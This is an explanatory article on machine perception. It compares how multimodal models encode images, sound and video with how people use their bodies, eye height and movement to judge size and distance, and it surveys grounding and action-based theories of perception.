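# Machine perception without a body: how models and people interpret images, sound and video

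## What a model receives and what a person perceives

Machine perception is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs classify or describe recordings from cameras, microphones and other sensors, or choose actions in response to them. Much of this work now uses multimodal models, which take in more than one kind of signal, usually text, images and sound, and answer questions about them in ordinary language. People take in the same kinds of signal through a body that moves, has a size and has needs. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers disagree about how much that difference matters, particularly about whether a system must act in the world before it can understand the world as people do.

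Suppose a hand reaches across a table and knocks a cup off the edge, and the cup breaks on the floor. Someone films this on a phone, uploads the video to a multimodal model and asks what happened.

### From pixels to embeddings

A camera stores each frame as a grid of pixels, with three brightness values (red, green and blue) for each pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. A microphone can record sound as 16,000 air-pressure readings a second. Video is a sequence of images, so one second of video at this size and 30 frames a second is about 4.5 million numbers. Such a sequence or grid of sensor readings is a scalar stream. Nothing in the stream marks where a cup ends and the table begins, and a small cup near the lens can fill the same pixels as a larger one farther away.

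Models rarely process every frame of a video. Google's documentation for its Gemini models gives a default sampling rate of one frame per second. A cup that drops from a table 75 centimetres high reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so at that rate more than half of such falls would happen entirely between two frames, and the model would receive a cup on a table followed by pieces on a floor. Several Gemini models also have a mode in which they can request particular stretches of the video at a different frame rate or resolution. This gives the model some choice over which parts of the recording to load, but it is still limited to the viewpoint chosen by the person filming.

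Most current models then treat a picture roughly as a language model treats a sentence. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, did the same with small squares of an image. For an image H pixels high and W pixels wide, with C colour channels, the procedure runs as follows:

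1. Cut the image into squares of P by P pixels. This gives N = HW/P² patches, or 196 patches for a 224 by 224 image and 16-pixel squares.
2. Unroll each patch into a single row of P² × C numbers, here 16 × 16 × 3 = 768.
3. Multiply that row by a matrix whose entries training has set. The result is the patch embedding, the list of numbers that stands for that patch inside the model.
4. Add a further list of numbers, also set in training, for the patch's place in the sequence.

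In the smallest of their networks, the embedding also has 768 entries, each a weighted sum of all 768 inputs, so this step need not shrink the data. Later layers repeatedly update each embedding with information from the others, so the embedding for a patch on the cup's handle comes to depend on the rim, the hand and the table edge.

The position lists initially contain no information about which patch lies above which, so the network has to learn this from examples. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their network on 1.3 million images, it trailed older designs by a few percentage points. Those designs build in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. With 14 to 300 million images, the network matched or beat them. The additional images made up for the missing assumption, though that assumption concerns only the flat space of the picture.

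These steps have changed little, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still describes them. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), an openly released model for text, images, video and sound, accepts larger images, of 1,024 to 13,312 patches, and then merges every four embeddings into one. It also compresses every two video frames into one, as does the model in *OmniGround* (2026), which uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels.

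Sound goes through a similar reduction. NVIDIA's model mixes the audio down to a single channel, which removes the small differences between the sounds reaching each ear that help a person hear which side a sound came from. It then converts the audio to a spectrogram, a table of the energy in each frequency band, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. Three stages of the audio encoder each halve the number of columns, leaving about 12.5 embeddings a second, or one for every 1,280 pressure readings. A short crash of crockery may fill three or four embeddings. The model orders picture and sound embeddings by time, so the crash sits next to the frames from the same moment, and a language model processes the whole sequence together with the user's question.

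None of this arithmetic connects an embedding with cups. Training does that, and Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TIPSv2*, count three dominant methods.

Contrastive training uses images paired with captions. The program computes one embedding for each whole image and one for each caption, scores every image against every caption in a batch, and adjusts the network so that matching pairs score high and mismatched pairs score low. If s(i, j) is the score of image i with caption j, the loss for image i is −log( exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ), leaving out a scaling constant. Suppose a batch has two captions, "a cup falls off a table" and "a dog runs on a beach". If the film's frame scores 2 with the right caption and 0 with the wrong one, the loss is about 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the loss is about 2.13 and the adjustment is larger.

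In caption generation, the network produces the text. *Let ViT Speak* (2026), for example, places the patch embeddings before the caption in the sequence. Training raises the probability of each caption word given the picture and the words before it.

Masked prediction needs no text. The program hides many of the patches, often 75 per cent, and the network predicts their embeddings. The targets are the embeddings that a slowly updated copy of the network computes from the complete picture. If the handle of the cup is hidden, the network has to infer it from the surrounding patches. *SigLIP 2* (2025) combines all three methods, adding masked prediction for the last fifth of training.

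A model can match a caption to a whole picture yet fail to match the patches showing a cup to the word "cup". Cao and colleagues tested for this by labelling each patch with the class name whose embedding was closest, then measuring how much the labelled regions overlapped the true ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On a benchmark with 150 classes, their earlier large model scored 3.5. When they applied the masked-prediction loss to the visible patches as well as the hidden ones, the score rose to 17.6, which still leaves patches and words poorly aligned.

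NVIDIA attached its picture encoder to a language model already trained on text. The first stage of training adjusted only the small network connecting the two, using about 9.35 million image-text samples, and later stages adjusted the rest. In all the methods above, success means matching a caption, an answer or another view of the same picture. The films and photographs are passive data, meaning they include no record of the learner's own actions, because it took none.

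### What accompanies the scene in a person

A person sitting at the table receives much the same light and sound, but also signals from their own body. Receptors in the muscles and joints signal the position of the arm and neck. The balance organs of the inner ear respond to turns and accelerations of the head. Receptors in the skin respond to the rim of the cup against the knuckles and, a moment later, perhaps to hot coffee. Interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, adds signals of thirst, warmth or alarm.

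Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of embodiment. External embodiment covers physical interaction with the surroundings. Internal embodiment is the continuous monitoring and regulation of the body's own state, such as its temperature, blood sugar and water balance. Reaching for a cup draws on an internal model of the body. The brain converts the cup's position relative to the eyes into a position relative to the hand, and it predicts how the movement will feel because sensory feedback arrives too late to guide it. Kadambi and colleagues consider internal signals a different sort of data from sight and sound, since an organism has to keep them within narrow limits to stay alive. They conclude that models need some equivalent, but report that nobody had yet built internal embodiment in the biological sense into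 a multimodal model.

Embodied reference is the use of one's own body, including its size, movements and needs, as the standard for interpreting sensory signals. By that standard, a person perceives a cup as within reach, light enough to catch, and full of something that will scald.

Sensors could deliver most of these bodily signals to a machine as further streams of numbers. In *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence*, Liang (2026) observes that AI has advanced mainly in text, vision and audio, but he also lists tactile gloves, fingertip touch sensors and gas sensors that stand in for smell. A person's raw signals also need interpretation, most clearly those from the eye, so the difference can't be put down to models receiving numbers and people having experiences.

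Human eyes jump from point to point about three times a second, and each jump, or saccade, sweeps the image across the retina. According to *Visual Stability and the Motion Aftereffect*, this sweep is indistinguishable at the retina from movement of the whole surroundings. If the eye rotates e degrees to the right and the room rotates w degrees to the right, the image shifts by s = w − e relative to the eye. An eye that turns 10 degrees right in a still room and a still eye in a room that swings 10 degrees left both give s = −10, so the two cases can't be told apart from s alone.

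The brain issued the command that moved the eye, so it can also use an efference copy, an internal copy of a motor command that lets an animal tell changes it caused from changes in the world. With this copy of e, the brain can recover w = s + e. In the first case, this gives −10 + 10 = 0, and the room seems to stay still. In the second, it gives −10 + 0 = −10, and the room seems to move. Anyone can make a still room appear to jump by pressing gently on the outer corner of one eye with the other shut, because the eye then moves without its usual command.

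Helmholtz and others had the idea in the nineteenth century, but the decisive experiments came in 1950. That year, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt in Germany proposed the efference copy, and Roger Sperry in the United States independently proposed the same mechanism under the name corollary discharge. A fly normally turns to follow a moving scene, but its voluntary turns do not trigger this reflex. *A History of Corollary Discharge* describes how von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed the horizontal movement of the image. The fly then circled continuously in whichever direction it had started. Normally the sensory signal, s, cancels the efference copy, e, but with the image reversed, s = +e. The sum is then 2e instead of zero, and the fly turns as if the scene itself had moved. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*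 adds that the fly's movement looked fairly normal in darkness.

Studies of primates also provide evidence. *Visual Space Constructed by Saccade Motor Maps* reviews work on a pathway that runs from a midbrain centre for eye movements through the thalamus to the frontal cortex. A human patient with damage to the thalamic part, and monkeys in which it was temporarily inactivated, misjudged how far a target had shifted. In *Perception during double-step saccades*, Zimmermann, Morrone and Binda (2018) studied people making two saccades in quick succession. The brain is thought to plan both saccades together and send a single copy of the command at the start. Perception was less stable during the second saccade, as that hypothesis predicts.

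The brain may not rely only on a copy of its eye-movement commands to keep the scene stable. *Transsaccadic visual perception of foveal compared to peripheral environmental changes* lists several complementary theories, including that the brain compares the scene before and after each saccade and that it uses particular objects as landmarks. A model that processes video from a phone receives no record of the commands that moved the hand holding it, so it can't use them to subtract the effects of that movement. It can still compare frames and look for landmarks, since those are in the video.

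### Grounding, and four views of it

An efference copy helps an animal work out what moved. A further problem is how an internal state comes to be about something, such as a cup. Harnad (1990) gave this problem its usual form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. A computer combines symbols by rules that depend only on their shape, and he asked how those symbols could have a meaning of their own, rather than only the meaning people read into them. His example was someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary alone. Every entry leads only to more characters, never to anything outside the book. He added that access to all of Chinese literature would not make the task easier.

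Harnad did not think attaching a camera was enough, because an internal copy of the light from a horse no more means a horse than the image in a camera does. He proposed that basic words get their meaning from learned detectors, which pick out what the members of a category have in common. A person with detectors for horses and for stripes could then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise one on first sight. He suggested that neural networks might learn such detectors from sensory copies paired with names, and training on images and captions looks much like this. But Harnad also required the system to discriminate, manipulate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to on the scale that people do, and he expected movement to matter as much as sensing. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he argued that language models are not the path to grounding,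 because definitions in words depend on a layer of words learned directly through the senses and movement.

"Grounding" has since acquired several meanings. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes them and restates Harnad's problem for systems that compute with lists of numbers. Two of these meanings matter most here. Referential grounding is the connection between an internal state and the thing in the world it is about. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris are both connected to the city in this way. Sensorimotor grounding is the connection between a concept or word and the perceiver's own sensory and motor representations, as when "football" is tied to the movement of kicking, the look of the pitch and the sound of the ball.

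A model trained on captions has something like the sensory half of sensorimotor grounding, since its embedding for "cup" lies near its embeddings for pictures of cups. It usually lacks the motor half, but there are exceptions. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with readings of body position and records of action. They also object that sensorimotor grounding only links one representation to another and doesn't explain how either is connected to the world. Harnad had treated that connection as unproblematic, an ordinary causal chain from the object to the senses and then to the changes left by past interactions with such objects.

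Researchers disagree about how much of that history has to be the system's own. On the action view, perception gets its meaning from what the perceiver can do and how its signals would change if it acted. On the observation view, enough images, sound and video contain the structure a learner needs to understand the world without ever moving. On the training-history view, an internal state is about something in the world if training preserved that state because it carried information about the thing, whether or not the system has a body. On the interaction view, a learner must be able to intervene and receive the consequences, but it can do this through a simulated world or a computer screen as well as through a physical body.

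## What images, sound and video leave undetermined

The four views disagree about how much a learner can get from recordings alone. Part of that disagreement is mathematical. A photograph of the cup fits scenes of many sizes, a recording of the crash fits sources at many distances, and a film fits several combinations of camera and room movement. A further quantity that the recording leaves out, such as a length, a time or a loudness, usually resolves the ambiguity, and it can come from a body or from other sources.

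### One picture, many sizes

In the simplest model of a camera, an object of width W at distance Z covers w = f × W / Z pixels. The focal length f, in pixels, measures how strongly the lens magnifies. If f is 500, an 8-centimetre cup at 0.4 metres covers 500 × 0.08 / 0.4 = 100 pixels. An 80-centimetre cup at 4 metres also covers 500 × 0.8 / 4 = 100 pixels. If the table, the hand and the rest of the room also grow tenfold, along with their distances from the camera, the factor of ten cancels at every point and the picture stays the same.

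Moving the camera does not settle which cup was filmed, because an ordinary film does not record how far the camera moved. A sideways move of b metres shifts the image of a point by f × b / Z pixels, so a move of 6 centimetres shifts the small cup by 75 pixels and the large one by 7.5. But a move of 60 centimetres in the larger scene also gives a shift of 75 pixels. *Quantifying Motion Excitation for Metric Scale Observability in Monocular Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2026) gives the general result that a single moving camera recovers the scene and its own path only up to one overall scale factor.

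Anyone who knows the size of the move, b, can calculate the cup's distance as Z = f × b / shift, or 500 × 0.06 / 75 = 0.4 metres, and then its width. An animal can use its body as a ruler in this way if it registers how far it has moved its head. A known distance between two lenses also works. *Honey, I Shrunk the Arc de Triomphe!* (Xiangli, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used stereo videos whose makers had stated the camera model, reconstructed each scene in arbitrary units, and scaled it by the ratio of the true lens spacing to the reconstructed one.

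Generative models have the same problem with scale. *Learn Your Scales* (2025) examines models that generate new views of a scene after a requested camera movement. For the same sideways move, edges in the generated images landed in widely varying places because the models had no fixed scale for the scene.

The focal length is often unknown too. Noor and Arifin (2026), in *Zoom In, Scale Out*, start from the fact that cropping a photograph and enlarging the crop twofold gives the picture that a lens of twice the focal length would take from the same spot. The original lens would also record this picture if the scene were squashed to half its depth. A car 4.5 metres long and facing the camera would then be 2.25 metres long and just as wide. Knowledge of shapes, such as the right angles of buildings, can reveal the squashing, but a flat wall facing the camera gives no such clue because squashing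 doesn't change its shape.

### Loudness and distance

Sound from a small source spreads over a growing sphere, so the power that reaches a microphone falls with the square of the distance. If the cup breaks at 4 metres instead of 0.4, the crash needs 100 times the power, or 20 decibels more, to register as strongly. Turning up the microphone's gain by 20 decibels would make up for the distance equally well in the recording. The review *Auditory distance perception in humans* gives the drop as about 6 decibels for each doubling of distance without echoes, and about 4 in one auditorium. It classes level as a relative cue, good for ranking two sources by distance but often useless for judging how far away one is. People do no better when level is their only cue. *Does Loudness Relate to the Strength of the Sound* describes an experiment in which listeners heard noises and pure tones over headphones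 with nothing to look at. Their estimates of loudness and distance both simply followed the level at the ear.

Echoes help listeners judge how far away a sound is. Sound that travels straight to the listener weakens quickly with distance, while sound that bounces around the room weakens slowly, by about 1 decibel per doubling of distance in one small auditorium. The ratio between the two therefore changes with distance, but it doesn't depend on the power of the source or the gain of the microphone. For sources off to one side, the difference in loudness between the two ears is another cue. According to *Neuronal Representation of Auditory Distance Percepts vs. Cues in Human Auditory Cortex*, such cues are most robust within one or two metres, where the listener can reach the source. Of these cues, NVIDIA's single-channel audio keeps only the echoes.

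*Dependence on Early and Late Reverberation of Single-Channel Speaker Distance Estimation* (Neri, Politis and Virtanen, 2026) tested how accurately a network can estimate a talker's distance from echoes alone. It used 2,500 simulated recordings of people talking 1 to 11 metres from a single microphone, and the network had no description of the rooms. When the recordings started at the instant of speech, the average error was about 0.14 metres, because sound travels at 343 metres a second and the length of the initial silence revealed the distance. Real recordings rarely include that instant. Without it, and with the talker's level unknown, the error was 1.29 metres, compared with 2.49 metres for guessing from the spread of distances alone. The early reflections off the walls mattered most, and removing them raised the error to 1.79 metres.

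A film that shows an impact can reveal when the sound was made, which the sound alone does not. At 100 metres, the sound arrives 0.29 seconds after the picture, or about nine frames later at 30 frames a second. At 4 metres, the delay is 12 milliseconds, less than the time between two frames.

### Did the camera move, or the world?

A film comes without an efference copy, and its camera can slide as well as turn. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Left Is Right?*, write out how the movements combine. For sideways movement near the middle of the picture, their equation reduces to

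image speed = f × (V − c) / Z − f × ω

where V is the sideways speed of the object, c that of the camera, and ω the rate at which the camera turns.

If a camera slides 6 centimetres to the right, a wall 4 metres away shifts by 7.5 pixels in the image. Turning the camera right by 0.86 degrees shifts the wall by the same amount, so the two movements are nearly impossible to tell apart when only the wall is in view. A cup 0.4 metres away shifts by 75 pixels when the camera slides, but by only about 7.5 when it turns. Comparing nearby and distant objects therefore reveals whether the camera slid or turned, but not whether the camera slid right or the entire room slid left, because the shifts depend only on how the camera and room move relative to each other. Viewers settle this by assuming that rooms stay still. This kind of assumption sometimes fails, as when a passenger feels their own train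 leave because the one alongside has started moving.

Models have had trouble identifying camera movement, which a film does determine. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) used clips in which only the camera geometry changed, and the models struggled to name even basic movements such as a pan or a zoom. Cheng and colleagues report that most models answer about half of left-or-right questions correctly, which is chance, while people reach 86 per cent. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 81.6 per cent over three tests of camera movement, about the same as the 80.4 per cent averaged by people in a 48-participant study. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 62.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 55.8. The comparison with people is fair in one respect, because the human viewers had not moved the camera either and so their bodies gave them no information about the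 shot.

### Gravity as a ruler

Passive data sometimes preserves size and distance. An object that falls from rest drops h = ½ g t² metres in t seconds, with g = 9.81 metres per second squared, so a fall of 1 metre takes 0.45 seconds and a fall of 10 metres takes 1.43 seconds. A scene scaled up tenfold therefore no longer looks the same as the original once something drops in it. In the first 0.2 seconds each cup falls 19.6 centimetres, which is 245 pixels for the small cup and 24.5 for the large one.

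The film alone is enough to calculate the cup's width. The cup's image accelerates at a = f × g / Z pixels per second squared, so W = w × g / a. For the small cup, w is 100 and a is about 12,260, so W is 100 × 9.81 / 12,260 = 0.08 metres. The focal length and the distance cancel out, provided that the cup falls parallel to the picture and the camera stays still. *Gravity as a Reference for Estimating a Person's Height from Video* (2019) applies the idea to people, who are briefly in free fall when they jump or run. *Gravity-Aware Monocular 3D Human-Object Reconstruction* (2021) extends it to thrown objects and recovers their position in metres and their speed in metres per second.

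Judging size from gravity requires no action by the observer, only the value of gravitational acceleration, which anyone can look up. The frame rate must also be known, because slowing the film of the small cup by a factor of √10, about 3.2, makes its fall look exactly like that of the large cup. This is why film-makers shoot miniatures at high speed and play them back slowly. The method also needs several frames of the fall, more than Gemini's default sampling would supply.

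Video generators learn from recordings of many falling things, but they do not seem to have calibrated themselves in this way. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) gave several generators a first frame showing a ball at a known height of 0.5 to 4 metres. In the resulting clips, the balls fell as if gravity were between 0.38 and 2.27 metres per second squared, near or below the Moon's 1.6. A wrong distance scale or playback speed could produce this result, so the researchers also had the generators show two balls dropped together from different heights. The squares of the two fall times should have the same ratio as the heights, t₁² / t₂² = h₁ / h₂, whatever the scale, frame rate or strength of gravity. Most of the generators failed that test too, so a wrong unit can't be the whole explanation.

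Gravity also helps determine scale when a camera moves. A phone's accelerometer responds to gravity and to the phone's own acceleration in the same units. Images give the phone's path up to an unknown scale, which the accelerometer fixes. *Quantifying Motion Excitation for Metric Scale Observability in Monocular Visual-Inertial Odometry* adds that the camera has to speed up, slow down or turn a corner, because at constant velocity its own acceleration is zero at every scale.

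### How models put metres on a photograph

Models nevertheless estimate distances in metres from one ordinary photograph, a task known as metric depth estimation. They use three sources of information that the pixels don't contain.

- Objects and rooms come in typical sizes, and a network picks these up in training. If cups are usually 8 centimetres wide and this one covers 100 pixels, one metre covers 1,250 pixels at that distance.
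- The focal length converts this into metres: 500 / 1,250 = 0.4. Many photo files record it, and some models estimate it when it is missing.
- The training pictures come with true distances, from laser scanners, depth cameras or computer-generated scenes.

*Depth Pro 2* (Hu, Mihajlovic et al., 2026) describes an Apple model that illustrates all three. The model estimates depth scaled by the focal length, then calculates distance using the recorded focal length or a second network's estimate of it. Apple trained the main network on 19 datasets, mostly computer-generated, and the second on Flickr photographs with recorded camera settings. Across eleven test sets, the model had the best average rank of eleven methods, both with and without the true focal length. The scores below are the percentage of pixels whose estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

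| Test set | True focal length | Estimated focal length |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI (driving) | 98.2 | 87.9 |
| ETH3D (indoor and outdoor) | 97.8 | 91.8 |
| HAMMER (tabletops) | 89.4 | 86.3 |
| DIODE (indoor and outdoor) | 74.2 | 69.2 |
| Booster (indoor, many shiny or transparent objects) | 65.7 | 43.1 |
| Spring (animated film) | 20.5 | 37.0 |

A model that does well on averages like these can still be badly wrong on some photographs. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven other recent models on 4,406 pictures of everyday scenes and counted a picture as a failure if fewer than half its pixels came within that factor of 1.25. The best model failed on 7.7 per cent of pictures when it had the true focal length, and no model got below 11.2 per cent without it. Multiplying the whole depth map by one correct number turned 98.3 per cent of all failures into passes.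 The models had mostly got the layout right but the overall size wrong, and the geometry does not determine overall size. Jiang and colleagues point out that a photograph of a blank wall may show a wall 1 metre away or 5.

One of their datasets allows a cleaner test of what the models use to judge scale. A robot arm carried a camera along the same path twice, once past a table with objects on it and once past the same table when it was empty. The models failed on 49 per cent of the pictures of the empty table and 30 per cent of the pictures with objects. The objects also improved the estimates for the background, so they helped to set the scale of the whole scene. Printed posters seem to have the opposite effect. In recordings of boards covered with them, nearly all the models placed the surface at about half its true distance, perhaps because print can be any size. Those were separate recordings,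 however, so something else may have differed.

Known objects do not set the scale reliably, though. Given a tourist photograph of the Arc de Triomphe, the model MoGe-2 estimated a plausible height for the people in front but a width of 18.8 metres for the arch, which is 44.8 metres wide. Xiangli and colleagues attribute the error to the training data, which consisted of laser scans of streets from cars, depth scans of rooms, and synthetic scenes, with few large landmarks measured in metres. They trained the model further on landmarks, using the map positions of photographs to set the scale, and its estimate rose to 43.4 metres.

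Enlarging the middle of a photograph doesn't move anything in the scene, so a model's distance estimates should stay the same. Noor and Arifin found that after a threefold zoom, Depth Anything V2, a widely used model that doesn't account for the camera, put the scene at about 0.35 of its earlier distance, almost as if the photographer had walked up to it. The estimated distances to people and cars shrank at least as much as those to walls and floors. Models that estimate the focal length did better, but their focal length estimates rose by a factor of only 1.6 to 2 instead of 3, because training pulls uncertain guesses towards the cameras in the training data. Supplying the true focal length removed the error from Apple's earlier Depth Pro model. Oddly, it also raised that model's typical scale error on normal photographs from about 15 to 21 per cent.

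In *Pumpire*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) put two stickers in each of 100 real places, filmed them, and compared models' estimates of the gap with tape measurements. In the 76 easier scenes, the best model using single pictures was off by 10.6 per cent on average, and the best using several frames by 10.8 per cent. In the other 24, many with reflective or transparent surfaces, the same two models were off by 185 and 43 per cent respectively. A depth camera had an average error of 839 per cent in those 24 scenes, but Chen and colleagues had chosen them because the camera's readings were unstable.

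### How people use their own size

People have fixed lengths to measure against, such as their eye height. For a point on level ground, *The Importance of Postural Cues for Determining Eye Height* gives the distance as d = E / tan α, where E is the height of the eyes and α is how far below the horizon the point appears. The same formula works on a tabletop, where someone whose eyes are 40 centimetres above the table and who sees the base of a cup 45 degrees down is 40 centimetres from it. For a cup ten times as large and ten times as far away to appear at the same angle, the viewer's eyes would have to be 4 metres above the table. The horizon also gives sizes. As *J. J. Gibson's "Ground Theory of Space Perception"* explains, it crosses every object standing on flat ground at the viewer's eye height. If the viewer's eyes are at 1.6 metres, a pole twice as tall as the point where the horizon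 crosses it is 3.2 metres tall at any distance.

Experimental evidence suggests that people use these angles. *Direct manipulation of perceived angular declination affects perceived size and distance* reports a study that optically changed the apparent angle below the horizon while people looked at a real scene. Their judgements of distance and size changed by matching amounts. Engineers use an equivalent method for vehicles. Zhou, Dai and Li (2019) obtain the scale of a moving camera's path from its known height above the road in *Ground Plane based Absolute Scale Estimation for Monocular Visual Odometry*.

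The distance between the eyes, about 6.3 centimetres on average, also provides a sense of scale. Two eyes provide two views at once, so they do the same job as the 6-centimetre camera move without any movement. In 1857 Helmholtz invented the telestereoscope, which uses mirrors to widen the effective distance between the eyes. According to *Independence of Size and Distance in Binocular Vision*, this makes the world look smaller, while narrowing the distance makes it look larger. The geometry predicts this, because with eyes effectively 60 centimetres apart, an 80-centimetre cup at 4 metres produces the same pair of images as an 8-centimetre cup at 0.4 metres does for ordinary eyes. How the brain produces the effect is less clear. Helmholtz thought it came from the eyes turning further inward, but the experiments in *Does Vergence Affect Perceived Size?* count against that explanation.

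People can judge the size of the world relative to their body from eye height and eye spacing, and a mismatch can distort how they perceive the world or their body. *The relationship between the body and the environment in the virtual world* (Mine, Ogawa and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that raised people's eye height in virtual reality and enlarged their virtual hands. Participants whose eye spacing stayed the same felt that their body was large.

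A picture on a screen removes much of the information about absolute size and distance. People reliably judge which of two pictured objects is farther away, but not how far away either is. Kim and Harris (2026), in *The influence of eye level and the horizon*, tried to restore these cues by projecting a life-size corridor onto a wall with its horizon at the viewer's eye level. Participants held a real object and adjusted a pictured one to match it. When they moved the pictured object along the corridor, their settings agreed with its size in the image. When they changed its size at a fixed place, they consistently made it too large.

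## The view that perception gets its meaning from action

Holders of the action view think a body contributes more to perception than measurements. Eye height and eye spacing give a viewer lengths that a photograph leaves out, but a recorded focal length or lens spacing can fill some of the same gaps. If a body contributed only such measurements, engineers could make up for its absence by supplying a few more numbers with the picture.

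*Action-based Theories of Perception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) distinguishes two ways perception can depend on action. The dependence is instrumental when movement just changes what reaches the senses, as when someone turns round to see what is behind them, and nobody disputes that this happens. It is constitutive when the ability to act, or knowledge of what acting would do, is part of perceiving itself. Holders of the action view make the constitutive claim, which has a long history. George Berkeley argued in 1709 that people can judge distance by sight only because they have learned what they would feel after walking or reaching that far.

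### What a thing offers

The American psychologist James Gibson gave the view one of its central ideas, the affordance, which is what a thing offers a creature of a given size and ability. A seat 45 centimetres high is something to sit on for an adult whose knees are at about that height, but something to climb for a toddler whose knees are at 20 centimetres. The ratio of seat height to knee height, about 1 for the adult and 2.25 for the toddler, matters more than the height in centimetres. Gibson held that people perceive affordances directly, without first measuring an object and then working out its uses.

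If a viewer and the room were both ten times as large, the ratios between the viewer's body and the objects around it would be the same. A perceiver can therefore see what it can reach or step over by using its own dimensions as the scale, without knowing any sizes in metres. A model trained on captions can learn that adults sit on chairs and toddlers climb them, so it can describe the affordances that things have for people, but they have no affordances for the model itself because it has no size of its own.

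Gibson did not think perceivers had to cause their own movement. He expected someone carried through a room to pick up the same patterns in the changing light as someone who walked.

### Seeing a sponge and squeezing it

In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), the experimental psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë put more weight on the perceiver's own movements. They started from the idea that nothing in the nerve signals the brain receives from the eyes, ears and skin marks which are visual. They compared the brain to a team of engineers steering an underwater vessel by remote control after a sea monster has scrambled the cables. The screens and dials no longer make sense, but the engineers can press each button, watch what changes, and work out which lights belong to the cameras and which levers turn the vessel.

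The engineers would be learning sensorimotor contingencies, the laws governing how sensory input changes when the perceiver moves. For O'Regan and Noë, these laws make seeing different from touching. When someone looks at a sponge, its image grows as they approach and vanishes when they blink, and its far side comes into view only as they walk round it. When they hold the sponge, blinking and lighting make no difference to how it feels, the hand can enclose front and back at once, and the sponge gives way when squeezed. On this account, feeling the sponge as soft means knowing that it will yield if pressed, rather than simply receiving a sensation through the skin.

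The account also explains how a perceiver could detect a shape without knowing the code its nerves use. Suppose a very long horizontal line runs across the whole view, so that brightness depends only on height and I(x, y) = g(y). If the eye moves a distance d along the line, the image becomes I(x + d, y) = g(y), which is the same image, so the nerve signal is also unchanged, whatever the code. If the eye moves upwards instead, the image becomes g(y + d) and the signal changes. A perceiver could therefore detect straightness even if someone had shuffled the fibres of its optic nerve, provided it knew that its eye had moved. If nothing else is in view, a camera sliding along the line records the same film as a camera standing still.

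O'Regan and Noë require a perceiver to be using the laws that link movement to sensory change, not just to know them. Their example is a missile tracking an aircraft. When the missile turns left, the target shifts right in its sights, and the guidance system has mastered the laws of tracking if it handles such changes correctly. A broken system still receives the picture but no longer uses it properly. They apply this test to both machines and animals, so their theory does not restrict perception to living bodies.

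### The world as its own model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, applied a similar idea to machines. Many robots of the 1980s used their cameras to build an internal map, planned a route on it, and only then moved. Brooks instead connected sensors to motors through layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, with no central map. In 1991 he argued that the world is its own best model, because it is always up to date and a robot can check it by sensing again.

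O'Regan and Noë make the same claim about people. Someone looking at a room feels that they see all of it in detail, but O'Regan and Noë argue that the detail stays in the room and the viewer knows how to get it by moving their eyes. They borrow a comparison with a refrigerator light, which seems to be always on because it is on whenever anyone checks. As evidence they cite change blindness, in which viewers fail to notice large changes in a scene. But viewers could also miss these changes if their brains stored the details and didn't compare them before and after the change.

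A model given a recorded video can look at any frame again, but it can't look behind a cup in the scene unless the person filming did.

### The argument in premises

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. Sensory input alone has no interpretation.
2. People interpret their input by knowing how it would change if they moved.
3. Only a system that acts can have this knowledge.
4. Therefore, a system that never acts cannot perceive as people do.

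The conclusion concerns how a system perceives. It allows a model to give the same answers as a person by some other route.

Critics of premise 1 point out that the input contains a lot of information. Texture, shading, overlap and the differences between two eyes' views all indicate depth, and the motion of an object in free fall even reveals its size. But a single photograph is consistent with scenes of many sizes, so the premise is hard to reject for a single signal. It is much less secure for millions of signals, because regularities across them might narrow down their causes.

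An objection from neuroscience challenges premise 2, that people interpret input through its links with movement. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale proposed that conscious vision and the visual control of movement use separate pathways in the brain, and that the information guiding the hand never enters experience. If so, seeing and acting seem too loosely connected to support the action view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies. Experiments show that conscious vision does sometimes guide movement, and Noë claimed only that seeing depends on knowing the sensory effects of movement, whatever use the perceiver makes of it. The second reply defends the theory of sensorimotor contingencies better than it defends the theory of affordances, which is about what things are good for.

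Premise 3, that only acting systems can have such knowledge, attracts the most objections. Nineteenth-century critics of Berkeley noted that some newborn animals respond correctly to distant things as soon as they open their eyes, so evolution can supply knowledge that would otherwise come from practice. *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (2016) argues that a naive agent must act to discover space, but accepts that an agent already aware of space might not need to act. Recordings might also supply the knowledge, since film from a moving camera shows how images expand and shift. On three tests of identifying camera movement, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged about the same score as the people in a 48-participant study. O'Regan and Noë would answer that they mean a practical skill, like riding a horse, and that people don't acquire such a skill by naming movements.

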